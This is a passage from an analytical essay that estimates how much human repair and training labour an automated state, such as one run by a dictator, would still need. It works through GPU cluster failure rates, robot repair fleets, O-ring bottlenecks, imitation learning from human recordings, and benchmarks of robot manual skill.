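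A ruler could also build spare capacity so that fewer failures need a quick fix. If a second reactor can take over, the first can shut down, and a few experts can investigate it over the following week. Bainbridge noted that people are impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure.

The greater danger for a ruler may be losing skilled people too early. Suppose a plant's operators are spread evenly between the ages of 25 and 65, and nobody learns to run the plant by hand after automation. Half of those who know how will have retired after 20 years, and three quarters after 30. Governments already face a version of this problem as the programmers who understand their old software retire. The loss hardly matters if AI can handle every abnormal case within ten years, but if that takes thirty, the state will spend many years still needing a skill that few people have.

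Governments know how to preserve skills that people rarely use. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, notes that soldiers must stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real. Aviation regulators expect airline pilots to practice flying by hand, and *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* recommends this policy as a model for surgeons. A state could order its plant operators to take manual control for part of each shift and train on simulators. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice on the job. A government would find that expense easy to cut, since nothing would go wrong for years.

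Close surveillance of technicians could make the problem worse. According to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear that the airline's monitoring software will flag their deviations. Operators in a dictatorship would have more to fear from a recorded mistake, and so more reason to leave the automation on.

If the skills do disappear, the state becomes more fragile, but its people don't necessarily gain power over it. The last few experts could demand almost anything. Once they were gone, the ruler would still need their skills, but no workers would be left to bargain by withholding them.

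## How much repair work machines create

The number of people an automated state needs for repairs depends on how often its machines break down and how long each repair takes. A simple formula gives the number of breakdowns:

failures per day = number of parts ÷ mean time between failures, in days

Even very reliable parts produce frequent failures when there are enough of them. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on how AI chips exchange data, gives the example of a data center with 100,000 chips, where each network link runs for an average of five years between failures (its "mean time between failures"). Five years is 43,800 hours, so with 100,000 links, one fails every 26 minutes on average.

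A second formula gives availability, the share of time in which a machine is able to work:

availability = mean time between failures ÷ (mean time between failures + mean time to repair)

Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, calculated availability for Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with 1,168 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that most AI developers use. Each GPU server ran for an average of 67 hours between failures and took 0.3 hours to bring back, so it was available about 99.5 percent of the time (67 ÷ 67.3). Prompt repair can matter as much as reliable hardware. If each failure had waited three days for a technician, availability would have been about 48 percent (67 ÷ (67 + 72)).

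### A cluster of 100,000 chips

AI developers keep detailed records of failures because a training run usually needs all its chips to work at once. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about 78 percent of them from confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The run used 16,384 GPUs. Scaling it up takes two steps:

1. 419 interruptions ÷ 54 days = 7.8 a day.
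2. 7.8 × (100,000 ÷ 16,384) = 47 a day, or one about every 30 minutes.

Other figures from Meta fall on both sides of this estimate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate at one failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. But it also describes a job on about 32,000 GPUs with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. With eight GPUs to a server, that would be 29 a day at 100,000 GPUs. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) found that the time between failures is inversely proportional to the number of GPUs, and its projections also imply about 80 a day. The rate depends partly on how strictly operators remove bad machines. On Delta, leaving out the worst GPUs would have raised the time between failures from 67 hours to 190.

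Few interruptions need a person straight away. Software restarted the Llama 3 job after most of them, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. Some faults need no repair. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures in 19 large jobs at the Chinese company ByteDance, and 73 percent in a study of 256 GPUs.

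Technicians still have to replace the parts that are really broken. If 78 percent of 47 daily interruptions come from hardware, that makes about 37 a day. If each took a technician two hours, nine or ten people a day could do the work, though others would have to look after the cooling and the power supply.

Finding a fault can take much longer than fixing it. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, 37 interruptions came from chips that produced wrong numbers, often without any error message. Engineers traced these interruptions to seven servers, and each investigation took several hours to several days. Automation left the hardest faults to people, as Bainbridge would have expected.

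### What happens when repair stops

If parts fail at a constant rate and nobody replaces them, the share still working after a time *t* is

share working = e^(−t ÷ mean time between failures)

*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If those rates apply to whole servers, a data center without repairs would keep 54 to 78 percent of its servers after a year and 5 to 30 percent after five years. A government could run its most important programs on the remaining servers.

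Machines that depend closely on one another lose capacity faster. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025) modeled a cluster of about 32,000 GPUs in which groups of 64 work as a unit, so that one failed GPU can idle the other 63. When 0.1 percent of the GPUs had failed, usable capacity fell to 94 percent. At 37 hardware failures a day, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would reach that failure rate in about three days without repairs. If each repair took four days, about 150 GPUs would be out of service at any time.

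### Robots that repair robots

Robots would add to the repair work as well as doing some of it. Suppose a state has 100,000 robots that each work 20 hours a day and need 0.02 hours of repair per working hour. Suppose also that robots can do 95 percent of this repair work. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how the calculation works:

1. The fleet works 100,000 × 20 = 2,000,000 hours a day.
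2. It needs 2,000,000 × 0.02 = 40,000 hours of repair a day.
3. Robots do 38,000 of those hours, and people do the other 2,000.
4. On eight-hour shifts, that takes 2,000 ÷ 8 = 250 workers a day.

Allowing for days off, the state would have to employ about 350 people. The robots would spend only 1.9 percent of their working time on repairs, or 3.8 percent if they took twice as long as a person. But if the robots were fragile enough to need 0.5 hours of repair per working hour and worked at half human speed, they would spend 95 percent of their time repairing one another.

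Robots could break down often and still meet the assumed rate. A robot that fails once a week, like the one Lee described with a worn-out elbow motor, works 140 hours between breakdowns, so each repair could take 2.8 hours. Lee told Cotra that an AI needing only a thousand humanoid bodies could get by with such robots by constantly repairing or replacing them, though he thinks the number needed is far higher.

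The share of repairs that robots can do also determines how long the fleet would last if the people left. Suppose each robot breaks down once a week and 5 percent of breakdowns need a person. A robot would last 20 weeks on average before a fault that no other robot could fix, and half the fleet would be out of action after about 14 weeks. To keep the fleet at full strength, factories would have to build 5,000 new robots a week. If only 1 percent of breakdowns needed a person, half the fleet would still be working after 16 months.

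### Why location can matter more than workload

The figure of 250 workers holds only if they can be wherever a robot breaks down. If the robots worked at 10,000 sites, such as substations, mines and pumping stations, and each site needed one person on call around the clock, the state would need 50,000 people. A week has 168 hours, so covering one post takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five with vacations, sick leave and training. The person on call at each site would have an average of 12 minutes of repair work a day.

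Changing the assumptions one at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Change | Workers a day for the repair hours | People employed to cover the sites |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 50,000 |
| Robots do 99 percent of repairs | 50 | 50,000 |
| Robots do 80 percent of repairs | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Robots need ten times as much repair | 2,500 | 50,000 |
| Every site needs both an electrician and a mechanic | 250 | 100,000 |
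| One person covers 20 sites | 250 | 2,500 |

Better repair robots would barely affect the total until they could handle every urgent fault at a site. A larger robot fleet would not matter much either, since it would have to exceed ten million before the repair hours alone required 50,000 people. The total depends most on how many sites one person can cover, which depends on how long a broken machine can wait. If every repair could wait for a weekly half-day visit, about 1,000 traveling technicians could look after all 10,000 sites.

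A ruler would have more trouble vetting 50,000 technicians than 250, but the 50,000 would work alone and far apart, which would make a strike hard to organize. Each would do 12 minutes of repairs a day, and so would also get little practice.

### Why a small remainder can hold up everything

Ironwood, a Google supercomputer for AI, has 2,304 host computers that control its chips. If each works 99.9 percent of the time and they fail independently, all of them work at once about 10 percent of the time (0.999^2,304). In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, Kremer (1993) applied similar reasoning to production in which a mistake in any one task can ruin the result. The title refers to the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In a simple version, a product needs *n* tasks and each succeeds with probability *q*, so the product succeeds with probability *q*ⁿ. If machines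 do 99 out of 100 tasks perfectly and the remaining task succeeds half the time, half the products fail.

The encyclopedia entry *O-Ring Theory* explains that Kremer also assumed several low-skill workers cannot replace one high-skill worker. If so, a ruler could not break a strike of expert mechanics by sending in many conscripts, unless AI instructions made up for their lack of skill.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a more general model of these "weak links." Total output *Y* depends on the output *Yᵢ* of each task:

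Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Jones and Tonetti assume that σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, is below 1. With two tasks and σ = 0.5, the formula becomes 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂. If machines and people each produce 2 units of their own task, total output is 1. If the machines then produce 200 units, output rises to 1.98, but it can never exceed 2 while people still supply only 2 units. Jones and Tonetti find that growth explodes only after machines take over the last weak links. Even when they assume that the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, this does not happen until around 2060.

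A limit on output can still be very high. In the fleet above, one hour of human repair supports 1,000 hours of robot work, so a ruler who wanted a secure and wealthy state rather than endless growth might accept that limit. The workers' leverage comes from the damage they can do by stopping work. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that damaging a single link can cause large losses. He was referring to hackers and other people who misuse AI, but a strike can also break a link.

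*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) shows that partial automation can also raise workers' income by making the tasks they still do more valuable. It argues that when tasks depend on one another, it is better to look at where the bottlenecks are than at the average share of work exposed to automation. An economy that is 99 percent automated could therefore rely heavily on people or hardly at all, depending on whether the tasks they still do are bottlenecks.

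Whether such a bottleneck is permanent depends partly on costs. According to *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), people can keep a physical task because automating it costs too much if computing power is limited, but if computing power grows without limit, they keep it only if no amount of computing could automate it. A ruler worried about strikes might pay for automation that no private firm would find worthwhile.

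### Spares, stockpiles and redesign

Engineers have already removed some of these bottlenecks from AI training. With the usual method, a single failed GPU stops the whole job. Salpekar and colleagues calculated that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would spend 10 of every 18 minutes recovering, leaving 44 percent of its time for useful work. They divided a cluster of 98,000 GPUs into 12 groups, so that if one failed, the other 11 could keep training while it restarted. They estimate that this raises useful time to 80 percent, although the GPUs fail just as often.

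Google did something similar with its chips. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes how optical switches route data around failed machines, and how Ironwood can run four large jobs with 16 blocks of 64 chips left as spares. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that training continues at about 97 percent of normal speed while a failed section recovers.

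Spare machines can also replace some of the skill that diagnosis requires. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) describes a system that removes a whole group of suspect machines when it cannot quickly find the faulty one. This wastes some good hardware, but the job can restart before anyone finds the fault. The state could ship broken machines to a central workshop, where a few experts would do work that once needed skilled people at every site.

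But redundancy works far better with repair than without it. Suppose either of two pumps can do the whole job, and each runs for a year on average between failures. If somebody fixes a broken pump within about three days, both will be down at once about every 62 years on average. If nobody fixes them, both will have failed after 18 months on average.

Backup machines are also little help when they depend on the same thing as the machines they back up. A second pump, for example, is useless if both pumps rely on the same failed power line. Delta had eight system-wide outages in about two and a half years, and GPU failures caused none of them. Three came from the network, two from the file system, two from maintenance and one from a tornado that disturbed the power supply.

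Stockpiles of spare parts can keep machines running for a while during a supplier's embargo or a strike at a parts factory. If 2 percent of a state's 10,000 servers fail each month, it needs 2,400 spare servers to maintain full capacity for a year. Somebody still has to install them, so a stockpile does little to reduce local technicians' power unless robots can do that job. Redesigning machines could make the work easier for robots. Lee suggested that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most tasks if people rebuilt the world's machines with bigger knobs. A government could begin with the machines it needs most, but replacing old power plants and pipelines would take much longer.

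### How soon things fail without people

Most of the times below are estimates from the failure rates and examples above. They would be longer if software could work around the faults, and shorter if a shared power or cooling system failed first.

| Time scale | What fails | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | A training run on 100,000 GPUs stops, typically within 18 to 50 minutes | No software restarts it |
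| Minutes | An electricity grid blacks out after a severe fault | Automatic controls cannot rebalance supply and demand |
| Days | A cluster of 100,000 GPUs uses up 1,000 spares in 3 to 27 days | 37 hardware failures a day, each disabling between one GPU and a server of eight |
| Days to months | Plants run out of fuel or treatment chemicals | Deliveries stop; a 30-day stock lasts 30 days |
| Months | Half of a robot fleet is out of action after 14 weeks | Each robot breaks down weekly, and 5 percent of breakdowns need a person |
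| Months | A data center loses 22 to 46 percent of its servers in a year | 2 to 5 percent fail each month |
| Years | Both machines in a backup pair have failed after 18 months on average | Each runs for a year on average between failures |
| Years | Data center chips wear out after five to seven years | AI Impacts' estimate of their working life, with no new chips |

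## Recording human skill to train robots

How much repair work robots can take over depends on whether engineers can give them manual skill. Nobody can write most of that skill down as rules, for the reason Polanyi gave, so robot companies record people at work and train neural networks on the recordings. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), a post by the robot AI company Physical Intelligence, says that language models alone don't solve the problem. These models learn from text, and people don't write down how to move an arm to clean a greasy pan.

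### How a movement becomes data

The most direct method is teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot at a distance, movement by movement. The roboticist Benjie Holson describes two common setups in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. In one, the person moves the arms of one robot and an identical robot copies them. In the other, the person wears a virtual reality headset and uses controllers or hand tracking. In both setups, the person repeats a 10- to 30-second activity hundreds of times. A computer records the robot's camera images and joint readings at each moment, along with the movement the person commands.

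Teleoperation produces recordings that fit the robot exactly, but everyone who records needs a robot. A hand-held gripper with a camera avoids this, since someone can carry it into a workshop and record its movements while doing a job with it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks describes two more methods in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. At MIT, Pulkit Agrawal's group built a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 centimeters from the wearer's own. The wearer's fingers move the robot's fingers, and touch sensors in the robot hand record the contact. Tesla had workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded T-shirts or picked things up.

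Film is easy to collect, but it contains no commands that a robot could carry out. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control*, fill this gap as follows:

1. They compress the video at each moment *t* into a set of numbers, zₜ.
2. One network compares zₜ with zₜ₊₁ and produces a much shorter code, cₜ, for the change between them.
3. A second network tries to predict zₜ₊₁ from zₜ and cₜ.
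4. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the prediction error.

The code is too short to hold the whole image, so it tends to capture what moved and can be used in place of the missing command. After this preparation, the system could learn new robot tasks from only 10 to 15 demonstrations.

### Why small errors grow

Imitation learning uses the same procedure that trains a network to recognize faces. The input is now oₜ, what the robot's sensors register at moment *t*, and the correct answer is aₜ, the movement that the person made. In its simplest form, training looks for the parameters θ that minimize

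L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ‖f_θ(oₜ) − aₜ‖²

which is the average squared difference between the network's movement and the person's. Taken literally, this can go badly wrong. If half the demonstrators reach around the left side of a pipe and half around the right, the movement with the smallest average error goes straight into the pipe.

Many newer systems avoid such averaging. Zhang and colleagues mix a recorded movement *a* with random noise *e* to get (1 − s)e + sa, where *s* runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all movement). The network learns to predict a − e, the direction from the noise to the movement. To move the robot, the system starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted directions until it reaches a movement to the left or right of the pipe.

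A harder problem is that skilled people rarely make mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from them. A robot that grips a bolt slightly off-center sees something a little different from anything in its training data. Its next movement is therefore a little worse, which takes it further from familiar situations. In a simple model, the robot has a probability *p* of making a mistake in each second and never recovers. In a task of *T* seconds, it will spend about pT²/2 seconds in error. With p = 0.001, that is about 5 seconds in a 100-second task and 20 seconds in a 200-second one. If it recovered from every mistake within a second, it would spend only about 0.1 and 0.2 seconds in error.

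Training on human corrections makes a robot more likely to recover from its mistakes. A person watches the robot work, takes over when it drifts off course and steers it back. Engineers add these corrections to the recordings, retrain the network and repeat the process, so the training data come to include situations caused by the robot's own mistakes.

In reinforcement learning, the robot attempts the task itself, and a computer adjusts θ to raise the robot's expected score, for example 1 for a finished job and 0 for a failure. Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* describes how Physical Intelligence uses this method to get past the limits of imitation. The method is better suited to jobs where mistakes are easy to undo, such as dropping a towel. A robot that strips the thread of a valve has created a second fault, so a repair robot would have to do much of its practice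 on scrap equipment or in simulation.

### How much the recordings help

Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, ran one of the largest tests of what human recordings contribute. In September 2026 it rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in robots running its Helix 2.5 model. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), announced that the robots did three household tasks without any new training. Salvador (2026) points out in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that they had already learned these tasks elsewhere, so only the homes and the objects were unfamiliar.

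The robots completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56 percent. *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, reports that they succeeded in 67 percent of attempts to make a bed, 62 percent of attempts to fold four towels and 40 percent of attempts to put away 13 to 15 toys. A trial counted as a failure if a single toy was left on the floor or a person intervened for safety.

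A comparison model trained on the same task recordings, but without Figure's general dataset, Index, completed about 9 percent of trials. Index consists of videos of people doing all kinds of work. According to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), none of the tested tasks made up more than 1.9 percent of it, so most of the improvement must have come from videos of people doing other things. But the comparison model started from random parameters, whereas Figure's previous model started from a network already trained on images and text. The gain from Index might have been smaller against that kind of model.

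Figure also trained models on four sizes of dataset, each twice as large as the one before. The error in predicting the robot's next movement fell with every doubling, and the first three results predicted the fourth almost exactly. Figure calls this a scaling law, but it applies to the accuracy of predicted movements. Figure compared finished tasks at only two points, with Index and without it, so the curve can't be used to estimate how much more film would bring the success rate to 90 percent. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid robots, argued on X that the 44 percent failure rate proves that imitation learning cannot generalize. That standard requires perfection, and a method that had learned nothing transferable could hardly have made 94 beds in unfamiliar bedrooms.

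Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) tests which recordings matter by training versions of a vision-language-action model with some recordings left out. This kind of model is a network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Its model first generates a short command, such as "pick up the pillow," and then produces one second of movement at a time. Every version trained on about 400 hours of recordings from the type of wheeled robot used in the test. The scores are the percentage of steps completed, such as putting an object in the right place, so the scoring is more lenient than Figure's.

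| Training data | Cleaning tasks | Moving unfamiliar objects into a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83 | 94 |
| Without images and text from the web | 82 | 74 |
| Without older recordings from other kinds of robots | 67 | 49 |
| Without recordings from stationary robots in many other places | 57 | 31 |

Much of the model's performance thus came from recordings of different robots doing different jobs. Training in a variety of places also helped. After about 100 environments, the model did nearly as well in a new one as a model that had trained there. If repair work is similar, a government could record many jobs at perhaps a hundred plants, rather than every job at every plant, and expect part of the skill to carry over to the rest.

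Video of people may not be enough to train robots without robot data. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues found in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* that human recordings improved results only after a model had trained on enough varied robot data. Navigation may be an exception, since Figure reported in *Project Go-Big* that its robots learned to find their way through cluttered homes from human video alone.

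### Who makes the recordings

Figure's *Introducing Index* reports that people were uploading 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day. At that rate, matching the 400 hours behind π0.5 would take about 13 minutes. Index grew out of a phone app with 264,000 downloads in 108 countries and more than 44,000 active contributors a week. Each 1,000 hours contain 373 different tasks in 116 places.

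The contributors, whom Figure calls Creators, film themselves at home or at work. Customers can also book a Creator to come and do chores while filming, and Figure will send Creators to businesses. Figure had paid $15 million for more than 16 million videos, an average of less than a dollar each. It planned to spend over $1 billion on data and computing in the following year.

A dictator might not need to pay for recordings, because the government could require power plant workers to wear head cameras. Workers who saw that they were training their replacements might do the job properly but keep their best tricks off camera. Figure already has trouble with contributors who cheat, so it uses automatic filters, discards near-duplicates and has analysts audit samples of each person's uploads. These checks can catch a worker who submits the same chore twice, but they are much less likely to catch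 a mechanic who leaves out a useful step that nobody else knows.

### Brooks's objection about touch

Brooks, whose companies have built Roomba vacuum cleaners and warehouse robots, thinks most of this effort is going into the wrong data. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers had already found ways to capture each of them. Telephone engineers, for instance, had worked out which parts of a sound people need to understand speech. No comparable technology exists for recording, storing and playing back touch. A film of a mechanic's hands doesn't capture the pressure, the vibration or the first hint of slipping.

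Brooks supports this with research on the human hand, which has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. In two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anesthetized, she drops matches, fumbles and takes four times as long. Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right thing. Most systems learn which movement should follow from the current sensor readings, while people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. In March 2025 he predicted that robots in use would remain far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036, and he repeated the forecast in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026).

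The match videos can also support the other side, because the woman did light the match with numb fingertips, using her eyes and what she could still feel in the rest of her hand. A robot lacks her lifetime of practice with working fingertips. She was also slow, but slowness matters less in a robot that can work 20 hours a day.

Cameras have since replaced touch in tasks where experts thought they could not. Brooks quotes Holson on the weaknesses of robot training, and Holson had designed 15 household challenges partly to expose them. Physical Intelligence completed 11 within months, including using a key and spreading peanut butter, with robots that had no force sensors. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson explained how. A camera on the wrist sees the rubber fingers and the object deform, and the network infers the force from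 that. For a soft pad, the relation is roughly

force = stiffness × compression

If a pad with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per meter compresses by 2 millimeters, it is pressing with 2 newtons, about the weight of a 200-gram object. Holson now thinks home robots are at least six years away, down from his earlier estimate of at least fifteen.

Repair work would test this substitute harder than peanut butter did. A tight steel bolt hardly moves before it breaks, so a camera can see little. A special-purpose sensor can help here, and human mechanics already use torque wrenches because their own sense of force is unreliable. Mechanics also work by feel behind panels, where no wrist camera has a clear view. Figure has begun to add touch sensors for such cases. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, robots with touch sensors and cameras in their palms could take out single pills, dispense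 exact amounts from a syringe and pick small parts out of clutter that the hand partly hid.

These results weaken Brooks's claim that visual data cannot be enough, at least for light household work. They do not refute his forecast, because Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded in only 52 percent of attempts on average. Some of the failures may come from a lack of touch sensing and others from too few demonstrations. Testing the same robot with and without touch sensors would help separate these causes.

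### Recordings of repair work

Little of the known data concerns repair. Figure lists an oil change and cleaning out kitty litter among the more unusual tasks in Index. The description of *Ep 161* of the investor Joe Lonsdale's podcast credits a robot from the company Generalist with repairing other robots, but gives no details. Most contributors film the work they do anyway, usually cooking, cleaning and laundry.

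A company or government could collect repair data without waiting for breakdowns by damaging a spare pump on purpose, having a mechanic repair the same fault 15 times, and then moving on to a different fault. Physical Intelligence needed less than nine hours of data for most of Holson's tasks. At nine hours each, recording 1,000 kinds of repair would take 9,000 hours, or a year's work for four or five people.

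That would cover each repair in one setting. Holson warns that a different table, different lighting or a different sock can make a robot fail, and that each step toward generality seems to take ten times as much data. Two such steps would raise the total to 900,000 hours, or 450 people working for a year, which is still a small workforce for a state. The research group Epoch AI cautions against assuming that a skill will transfer to new settings without evidence that it does. A robot trained on a spare pump in a workshop might not be able to repair one that has rusted in place for twenty years.

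Faults can also be staged only if somebody has thought of them. To repair other faults, a robot would have to combine familiar movements in a new order. Unscrewing a cover, unplugging a cable and lifting out a part recur in thousands of repairs, so demonstrations of common jobs can supply most of the movements for a rare one. Deciding which cover to open is harder to film, because the camera records that a mechanic went straight to the bearing but not what made them suspect it. Spoken commentary could supply some of this reasoning. Physical Intelligence's training data include sessions in which a person talked a robot through a task step by step, and mechanics could comment on their own repairs in a similar way, as far as they can put what they know into words.

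### Teachers and remote helpers

A worker who demonstrates a skill cannot take it back once it has been recorded. A mechanic on strike can refuse to fix the next pump, but the government keeps the recordings of earlier repairs, and every robot can use the network trained on them. The state would still need teachers whenever it bought new kinds of machines or robots kept failing at something. If 1,000 new kinds of repair appeared each year, it would need between 5 and 450 full-time teachers under the same assumptions.

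The people who demonstrate repairs to robots would have to be good at repairs themselves. By Bainbridge's argument, people who no longer repair machines for a living would lose practice, and eventually nobody might be able to demonstrate a difficult job on a new machine. Reinforcement learning could make up for this if robots can discover repairs by trial and error. A state that doubts robots can do this could keep a few workshops where people still do everything by hand.

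Robots may also need human help while they work. According to Salvador, 1X takes orders for NEO, a home robot whose owners can schedule help from a remote expert when a task is unfamiliar or complicated. 爱范儿 reports that operators in virtual reality headsets took over for almost anything moderately complex, such as fetching water from the refrigerator or folding a sweater. 1X trains its AI on those sessions so that the robot will need the operators less often.

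The size of the workforce depends heavily on how fast this happens. The fleet of 100,000 robots in the earlier example works 2,000,000 hours a day. If people controlled the robots 1 percent of the time, that would take 2,500 operators a day on eight-hour shifts, or 250 at 0.1 percent. These operators would have more immediate leverage than the teachers. If the teachers went on strike, the robots would keep doing the repairs they had already learned, and only new skills would be delayed. If the remote operators stopped work, every robot that got stuck would stay stuck until other operators took over, possibly from another country.

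## Tests of robots and AI-guided novices at manual work

Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that reasoning is often easier for machines than perception and movement. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky similarly said of building a robot at MIT that many everyday problems were much more complicated than the puzzles and games adults consider hard (Nautilus, *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science*, 2026).

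AI now proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and it writes most of the software at the leading AI companies. Yet when Quanta Magazine asked two leading roboticists whether their humanoids could handle any staircase or door, one answered "Not reliably" and the other did not think the problem was totally solved (*Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?*, 2026).

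A ruler could replace a skilled technician with a robot, or with an untrained person who follows an AI's instructions. If Moravec's paradox still holds, guided novices should be able to do the work before robots can, because the AI would need only the technician's knowledge and the novice would do the physical part.

### Language models in control of robots

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) tested how well general-purpose language models control robots. When the models chose each movement of a simulated arm, they completed between 0 and 5.5 percent of kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. They did much better when they supervised a separate network already trained to move the arm. No model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor.

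The models were also too slow to control a legged robot in real time, which takes about 83 commands a second. They needed 2.5 to 5 seconds to produce one. The researchers paused the simulation while the models worked, so legged robots would have done worse in reality. The delay matters less for an arm bolted to a bench, which stays stable between commands.

Newer models are much better. Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, reports in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) that language models now hold the top two places in its ranking, ahead of every model built for robots. The language models control robots by writing code, and those that code better usually control robots better (a rank correlation of 0.81 across 21 models). Progress in reasoning therefore seems to be improving robots' movement as well, which weakens the paradox.

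The best language model still completed only one in ten of the hardest tasks in a set of tests on real robots. Each success took about 30 minutes and cost about $115 in computing. Playground calculates that the best model would complete about nine in ten within a year if progress continued at the pace since September, but only about a quarter at the pace of the past two years. Much of the recent jump came from two models released about a week apart, so the faster projection is based on very little data.

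### Epoch AI's fourteen tasks

In *Where Autonomy Works*, written for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed how well robots could do 14 tasks as of February 2026. They looked for the best robot of any shape and excluded machines that follow a script or are controlled by a human operator. The table gives the results most relevant to maintenance, with some easier tasks for comparison.

| Task | Success rate | Speed | New objects or places |
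|---|---|---|---|
| Picking warehouse items | Over 99% | Close to a person's | Many kinds of object, in a space designed for the robot |
| Folding napkins | 99.4% of more than 850 | 60% of a person's | Worked in several new places |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 95% | About a fifth of a person's | 50 unfamiliar items in a new home |
| Sorting packages | About 95% over an hour | A quarter of a person's | Not shown |
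| Plugging in rigid connectors, such as USB and HDMI | 100% | 27 seconds each | Four types of connector, all within easy reach |
| Plugging flexible cables into battery packs | 99%, according to the manufacturer | A person's | Not reported |
| Threading shoelaces | 83% | A fifth of a person's | Not shown |
| Turning a key in a lock | Unclear | A fifth of a person's | Not shown |
| Connecting cables inside a PC case | No robot had tried the full task | | |
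| Assembling IKEA furniture | Only fragments shown | | |

Robots were in full commercial use for two of the 14 tasks, picking warehouse items and inspecting things underwater. Robots move around more reliably than they handle objects because small errors matter less when moving around. A robot can cross a room 10 centimeters off course, but it would miss a glass if its reach were off by that much. A state could therefore automate much of its inspection well before its repairs.

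Assembly was much further behind. In the closest attempt at assembling IKEA furniture, a robot positioned the planks and a person drove all the screws. Rivière and Denain consider the main obstacle to be transfer to new objects and settings. For example, the robot that unlocked a door turned its key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had learned to open only that lock. A maintenance robot with the same limitation would need new training for each model of pump.

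Slowness is less of an obstacle. It keeps broken machines out of service for longer, but a slow robot on site can still be better than a faster technician who has to travel. Suppose a machine runs for 100 hours between failures. If a technician on site can fix it in 2 hours, it is available 98 percent of the time (100 ÷ 102). A robot on site that takes 10 hours would lower that to 91 percent, but a technician who first has to travel for 24 hours would lower it to 79 percent.

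Factory trials since then show that robots can do a narrow job reliably. According to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), a robot at a Chinese electronics manufacturer completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. If the tasks were alike and independent, its true error rate was probably below about 0.13 percent. Another robot of the same model cut screw threads into seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with a worker's 18. The companies themselves reported both robots' results. But according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*, BMW admits that the humanoid it is testing to move car parts is slower than its workers.

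Companies can teach robots narrow skills quickly. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a firm whose robot learned, after four days of training and testing, to smooth the rough edges of spacers used in its own assembly. At four days each, 1,000 such skills would take 11 teams about a year. Many repair skills would probably take longer, because repairs vary more than factory tasks.

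### Chargers, tubes and LEGO

Success rates from company demonstrations are hard to compare because each company chooses its own task. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten robot control models on the same 18 tasks, using real two-armed robots. Each model trained on 100 demonstrations of each task, then attempted it ten times. Three people scored every attempt without knowing which model controlled the robot.

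The best model, π0.5, completed 23 of its 180 attempts, or 12.8 percent. Together, the ten models did best at stacking bowls, with 33 successes in 100 attempts. On the tasks most like repair, they fitted tubes into narrow holes twice in 100 attempts, took LEGO bricks apart once and never plugged in a charger.

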